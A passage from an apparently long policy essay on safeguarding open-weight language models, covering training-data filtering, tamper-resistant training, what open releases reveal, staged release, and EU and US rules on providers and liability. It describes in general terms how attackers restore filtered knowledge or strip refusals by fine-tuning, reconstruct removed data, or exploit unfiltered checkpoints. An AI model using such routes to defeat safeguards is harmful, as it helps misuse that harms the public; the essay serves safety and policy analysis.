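According to Casper and colleagues, published work suggests that filtering training data works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without precise knowledge. Computer security is especially difficult because the knowledge needed to attack a program is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it.

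*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A long article with one dangerous paragraph could then be kept without that paragraph. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a very large model's training data, but it concerns what the model knows, and larger models are also better at using documents in a prompt. This is one reason to doubt, as O'Brien does, that aggressive filtering will keep working as models improve. A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a capable enough model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics, and that no filter could prevent this without severely weakening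 the model. Casper and colleagues also list this as an open question.

Developers of biological models already rely on data filtering. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, and the protein model ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that findings from text models may not carry over to these systems. The study measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability in protein models of several sizes trained on filtered data.

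Moonshot AI has tried filtering on a much larger model. It removed data about cyberattacks from the pretraining text and later reinforcement learning of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It failed twice as often as that version but still outperformed Kimi K3. These scores are for the model as Moonshot built it, and don't show how much of the gap fine-tuning would close. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier" of cyber capability, but a model slightly behind the best closed models would meet that standard without any filtering.

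### Training the weights to resist tampering

Other methods, such as circuit breaking, try to make finished weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Some others simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks work less well.

Developers of these safeguards often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same methods, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for only a narrow range of attacks, so it fails against others. Methods that hold longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

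The tests are also inconsistent. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but according to *TamperBench* (2026), they tested them with such different attacks and measures that nobody can tell which is most promising. *TamperBench* offers a shared set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some of which have defences. This should at least make it harder for developers to pick only the attacks that their own methods survive.

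Casper and colleagues suggested that these methods might work better if developers applied them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as the test case. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to match an unfiltered model's prediction error as a model trained with filtering alone. That is a large gain, although a billion parameters is very small by current standards. The trade-off between this resistance and performance on other text improved as model size increased.

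### What an open project gives away

A company that filters its training data can keep the raw data, the filter and any unfiltered model private. Fully open projects publish these materials so that others can check and repeat their work, but any of them can also help someone restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

EleutherAI ran into this conflict with its own study. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the collection of removed documents as a precaution, but this achieved little. Others could work out which documents were removed, because the filter's code is public and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face includes the complete unfiltered training data. The collection also includes the unfiltered model, which people need to check that filtering caused the difference. Releasing all this probably did no harm, because the target knowledge was a fairly harmless stand-in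 and the models are weaker than other open ones. But if a project released both versions of a model near the frontier, an attacker would download the unfiltered one.

The removed documents and the filter are less dangerous than an unfiltered model, but either could save an attacker much of the work of finding suitable text. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good data is the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge, publishing either weakens the safeguard.

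Filtering pretraining data suits fully open projects better than circuit breaking does, because these projects also release intermediate checkpoints. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* page, for example, describes 18 models, with 101 checkpoints for those from the main stage of pretraining. When a project filters its data from the start, the model lacks the removed knowledge at every checkpoint. But when it adds a protection such as circuit breaking after pretraining, the last checkpoint before that step is an unprotected copy of the model.

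### Possible compromises

A project could publish the filtered training data but withhold the removed documents, the filter and any unfiltered model. The released model would still be fully open, because the published text is exactly what it learned from. BigScience withheld more than this when it released only part of ROOTS. However, outsiders could not check the filter for mistakes, such as the removal of harmless text by minorities, which word lists caused in earlier corpora. Withholding the removed documents also offers little protection if the raw text comes from a public archive, since anyone could compare the published data with the archive to find what is missing.

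Cryptography might one day let developers prove that they left a certain kind of data out of training without showing the data. Casper and colleagues describe a way to do this, called "proof of training", but it currently takes far too much computing for models with billions of parameters.

Vetted access gives the sensitive parts only to approved researchers. People must already register to download WMDP's target papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a training technique that produces one model with the dangerous ability and one without, so a developer could reserve the first for trusted users. Someone must judge the applications, which is hard for a volunteer group, and a single leak defeats the vetting.

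In a staged release, a developer offers the model to a small group or as an online service before publishing the weights. Staging gives no protection once the weights are out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven days before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that the model performed significantly below the most recent leading models in preliminary cyber tests. Eleven days is enough for a first check, but the check helps only if the developer is willing to change its plans when the result is bad.

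A developer could also give each user only part of the model, though that would not be an open-weight release. It could keep some layers on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. A more ambitious option is an unextractable model, which is spread over a network so that nobody has all the weights.

Staged release is also difficult for a project that works in public, as Marin does. If it publishes checkpoints during training, it has no private period in which to test the model.

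These compromises seem worth the loss to research only for a project whose model is nearly as capable as the best open-weight models in a dangerous field. Such a project should first hold back any unfiltered version, since releasing it would make the other precautions pointless.

### What projects tested before release

Few developers of open-weight models report testing them against tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. The developers of six reported removing unsafe training data, and only those of gpt-oss reported tests of harmful fine-tuning. None reported a staged release or training a model to resist tampering. Some may have done these things without reporting them.

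*Olmo 3* (2025), which presents fully open models, reports safety benchmarks that Ai2 ran during development and four more that it added for the final evaluation. One of these contains 320 harmful prompts, and others measure bias. These tests help a business that wants to run a model as released, but they don't show what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more suitable procedure. The Swiss developers run standard benchmarks on each candidate for release, then evaluate it by hand, and a single risk that is both likely and severe can block the release. They also make a version of each candidate without refusals and give outside testers early access to it, so that the tests measure what the model can do. This reveals only knowledge the model already has, so a full test would also include fine-tuning the model on dangerous subjects, as OpenAI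 did with gpt-oss.

EleutherAI's tampering experiments show that a smaller group than the makers of Olmo or Apertus can do this work with help. AISI staff took part in the study and supported the computing, and the experiments ran on Isambard, a British research supercomputer.

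## Who is answerable in law

Suppose several hundred volunteers design a language model. A public supercomputing centre trains it, and a company coordinates the project and hosts the weights. A stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it to give advice on home repairs and sells it as an app. A user follows the app's instructions for wiring a heater and is badly burned. In the EU, the company probably had to publish some documentation about the model, and the app's seller will probably have to pay for the injury. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't require anyone to report the accident.

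### The provider of a model with many makers

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, on the provider. The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. This definition fits a single company much better than a large group of collaborators. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore covers collaborations separately, saying that the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the collaboration itself, depending on the case. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading.

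A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository remains its provider. Hosting the weights therefore doesn't make the company in the example answerable, but coordinating the project probably does. The supercomputing centre only supplied a machine, so it doesn't fit the definition of a provider.

BigScience is a harder case than the example. BLOOM was released under BigScience's name, and its licence is an agreement with "the participants of BigScience". The Act's definition of a provider includes an "other body", which might cover an informal group. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a group with no legal existence and no money, so it would have good reason to pursue the coordinator instead. French public bodies said Hugging Face orchestrated or coordinated the work. If the Act applies to BLOOM at all, Hugging Face is the most likely provider.

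Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face before then, so an Nvidia subsidiary could become responsible for BLOOM's paperwork. The Commission does not expect providers of these models to retrain them, or to recover information about the training data that is lost or disproportionately hard to find, but the providers must disclose and justify the gaps.

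In most community projects the host kept the final say over release, so the Commission's rule puts the duties roughly where the control was. The rule helps much less when a project has no coordinator, as with EleutherAI in its first years or a decentralised training run that nobody manages. The provider might then be whoever uploaded the weights, possibly a single volunteer.

### Research models and commercial activity

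The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, reads this to cover models whose release is "primarily" a scientific contribution, which is more generous than the Act's wording. BigScience was a research workshop, but it gave everyone the right to sell BLOOM and products based on it, so it is difficult to argue that research was the model's sole purpose.

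The Act also applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying a model for free. The EU's general guide to product rules says that a non-profit may be acting commercially, depending on the product, how regularly it is supplied and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities normally don't count. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* also cites a related cybersecurity law, whose drafters did not regard free software as commercial if its makers earn nothing from it, but acknowledges that the boundary for AI models is still unsettled. A volunteer who uploads one small model is probably safe, but an institute that publishes a new model every few months, or a company that hosts a community project to attract customers, can be much less sure.

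### What open-source providers still have to do

A provider that falls under the Act is exempt from some duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and does not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most advanced models.

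| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to developers who build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
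| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The Commission explains that the two duties on data remain because a developer can publish weights under an open licence without revealing what the model learned from or whether its makers respected copyright. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of these duties, requires the copyright policy to respect authors and publishers who have reserved their rights. Apertus's rule of skipping websites that refuse AI crawlers is thus close to a requirement the law now places on every provider. Fully open projects should find the summary easy to write, since they have already published the data or a way to rebuild it.

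It may be that no one has to report the burned user's accident. Only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents involving a model (last row of the table). The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems, but the strictest apply to listed high-risk uses, which are unlikely to include a home-repair app.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a small non-profit the maximum fine is therefore €15 million, five times Hugging Face's estimate of what BLOOM's computing grant was worth. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would stop official downloads but would not remove the copies people already have.

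### Whether a behavioural-use licence qualifies

BLOOM's licence forbids 13 kinds of use, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept it as free and open-source. In one passage of its guidelines, the Commission allows no restrictions on use except requirements to credit the makers and share the model on the same or comparable terms. It rules out research-only licences and those that, like Meta's Llama 2 licence, require large companies to ask for separate permission. But a few paragraphs later, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target anyone.

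Some of BLOOM's terms fit that description well, such as the bans on exploiting minors and on fully automated decisions that harm people's legal rights. The ban on medical advice is more doubtful because it has no exceptions. The duty to label all machine-written text applies to harmless uses as well as risky ones. A shorter licence aimed at a few serious dangers would have a better chance than BLOOM's.

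Failing this test would mostly be a nuisance for a project like BigScience. The provider would have to keep technical documentation up to date, inform other developers and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. BLOOM's scientific papers already contain much of the required information, but someone would have to maintain it for years after the volunteers had left.

The Commission also lets open-source providers check who their users are for safety or security reasons, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A project can therefore put some safeguards on downloads without losing the exemption. If it collects personal data for any other purpose, the Commission treats that like charging a price.

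### The two FLOP thresholds

The Commission uses training compute as a first test of which rules apply. It generally regards a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. For ordinary large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation of training compute used for BLOOM, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

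| Model | 6 × parameters × tokens | FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 6 × 8.6 billion × 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Below both lines |
| Comma, longer run | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Just below the lower line |
| BLOOM | 6 × 176 billion × 0.366 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Between the lines |
| Covenant-72B | 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Between the lines |
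| Apertus, larger version | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Between the lines |

BLOOM and Covenant-72B are thus probably general-purpose models, but BLOOM used only about 1/26 of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Covenant-72B about 1/21. The larger Apertus model is much closer to that threshold. Training it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 would have put it over, and its makers would have lost the open-source exemption.

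The lower threshold's effect on community projects is deliberate. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation. Several of its original example models had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

Openness could affect whether a model near the upper computing threshold crosses it. A provider must count the computing it used to generate synthetic training text, unless that text is publicly accessible. A project that publishes its generated text therefore has a lower total than a company that does the same work but keeps the text private.

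Neither number is conclusive. A provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. The Commission's power matters for open-weight models because better training methods can make a model more dangerous with little extra compute.

### When the stranger becomes the provider

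Most people who fine-tune a model do not become its provider. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

A third of BLOOM's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 122 billion tokens. BigScience used 13 billion tokens to fine-tune BLOOM into BLOOMZ. The seller of the repair app would almost certainly use far less compute than the threshold and so would not become the model's provider. An outside developer who exceeded it would have to document only the modification and the new data, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the developer would take on all the duties for such models.

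If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently be large enough to count.

The one-third test works reasonably well for paperwork about training data, since a small modification adds little data, but it is a poor guide to danger. The *Deep Ignorance* study restored some of the filtered biology knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, while a third of the original training would have been about 183 billion. Removing a model's refusals can take even less. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change significantly alters systemic risk. But someone who removes safeguards in order to commit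 a crime is unlikely to notify the Commission either way, so it is more useful to require the original provider to test for such changes before release. The EU requires this only for models with systemic risk.

### Who pays for the injury

The Commission's guidelines leave liability to other laws. The most important one for the burned user is the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective products, including software, without the victim having to prove carelessness. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

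The user would therefore claim against the app's seller. Under the directive, the user would have no claim against the volunteers if they worked outside a commercial activity. The liability of the company that coordinated them is less certain, because a court would have to decide whether the company's part in the project was commercial, and perhaps whether a file of weights counts as software.

If the stranger had published the app's code as a hobby and given it away, the directive might not help the user. The user would then have to prove negligence under national law, by showing that a particular person was careless and that this led to the bad wiring advice. That is difficult when hundreds of people made the model. In many countries an informal group cannot itself be sued, so the claim would have to name individuals or an organisation behind them. A volunteer who checked translations faces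 little risk of liability, but a project's leaders might face more.

A project has good reason to form a legal entity, as EleutherAI did in 2023. The entity gives an injured person someone to sue and makes it less likely that volunteers will be held personally liable.

### The United States: voluntary rules

American federal policy puts no comparable duties on the makers of open models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary programme for models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The final order does not mention open weights, and states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing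 for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models.

On 4 August officials told leading AI companies that the programme would not test open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This exception removes no legal duty, because the tests were voluntary. It is still odd, because open models need testing before release more than other models do.

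The exemption's scope is also uncertain. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that the government has not published the programme's rules and that it is unclear which models they cover. As the title suggests, the voluntary programme may work like a licensing system in practice for companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but a volunteer group with no government contracts has less reason to cooperate.

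On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a safety accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

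If Congress did so without changes, community projects would struggle to comply. BigScience had no board, and the accord calls for companies to monitor their models in use, which a project that releases weights cannot do. An outside audit before release would suit these projects better, provided someone else paid for it. An executive order issued the same day calls for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI, but Business Standard reports no new duties for developers in the order.

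Congress has also considered a bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq. It would preserve laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to everyone, which should include state negligence law. An American in the burned user's position could therefore still sue.

### Rules based on where a model comes from

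In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), finds that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairs compare the models' spread to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to pay to remove.

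Some US lawmakers want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. These are recommendations, but the government has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies.

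The rule's effect would depend largely on whether "PRC-developed" covers American fine-tunes of Chinese models. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and many other open models published in the United States are also built on Chinese ones. Including them would affect universities and volunteers who work on federal contracts and build on the best available weights, but excluding them would let a company avoid the rule with a little fine-tuning.

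The chairs' other main proposal, a national programme for American open-weight models, could help community projects. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the programme would include public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Marin and Ai2 lack these things. However, the chairs aim to compete with China on price and performance, and companies might receive most of the support.

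Chinese rules could matter as much. If the Chinese government required a licence to publish weights abroad, foreign developers who build on Chinese models would depend on its decision as well as on the company's willingness to publish.

### Should community projects be exempt?

The case for exempting community projects rests on their limited resources and their benefit to the public. Compliance work that a large company gives to its legal department would take a volunteer group's few organisers away from work on the model. Heavy duties could also drive away hosts, and most of these projects cannot train anything without one. Many projects already publish more about their models than the law requires of companies, so making them file a second set of documents would add little.

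These are good reasons to exempt a model like BLOOM or Comma, which adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already download. They don't apply to a model that can break into company networks, which does its victims just as much harm if volunteers made it, and which its makers cannot recall. Those who favour duties that follow capability, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, would therefore require tests of both open and closed models once they are powerful enough, and exempt weaker ones.

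An exemption for openness is also a clumsy way to protect small groups, because Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia also release open-weight models and can afford lawyers and tests. The reported American exemption spares Chinese companies' open-weight models whatever their size or ability. The EU's exemption is better designed because it ends when a model has systemic risk, whoever made it. But the EU mostly measures that risk by training compute, and its rules for general-purpose models don't cover some specialised ones. For example, the Commission says a model trained only to simulate physical systems is outside the rules, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained only on genomes or proteins would probably be outside them for the same reason, although biology is one of the fields where experts worry most about misuse.

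Basing duties on capability is the better principle, if the threshold is high enough to exempt nearly everything community projects have made so far. The rare project that crosses it would need help with testing from a public body like AISI, and one organisation that is clearly answerable from the start. Public bodies that grant computing time are well placed to insist that a project name its provider and set aside time for testing before it trains anything.
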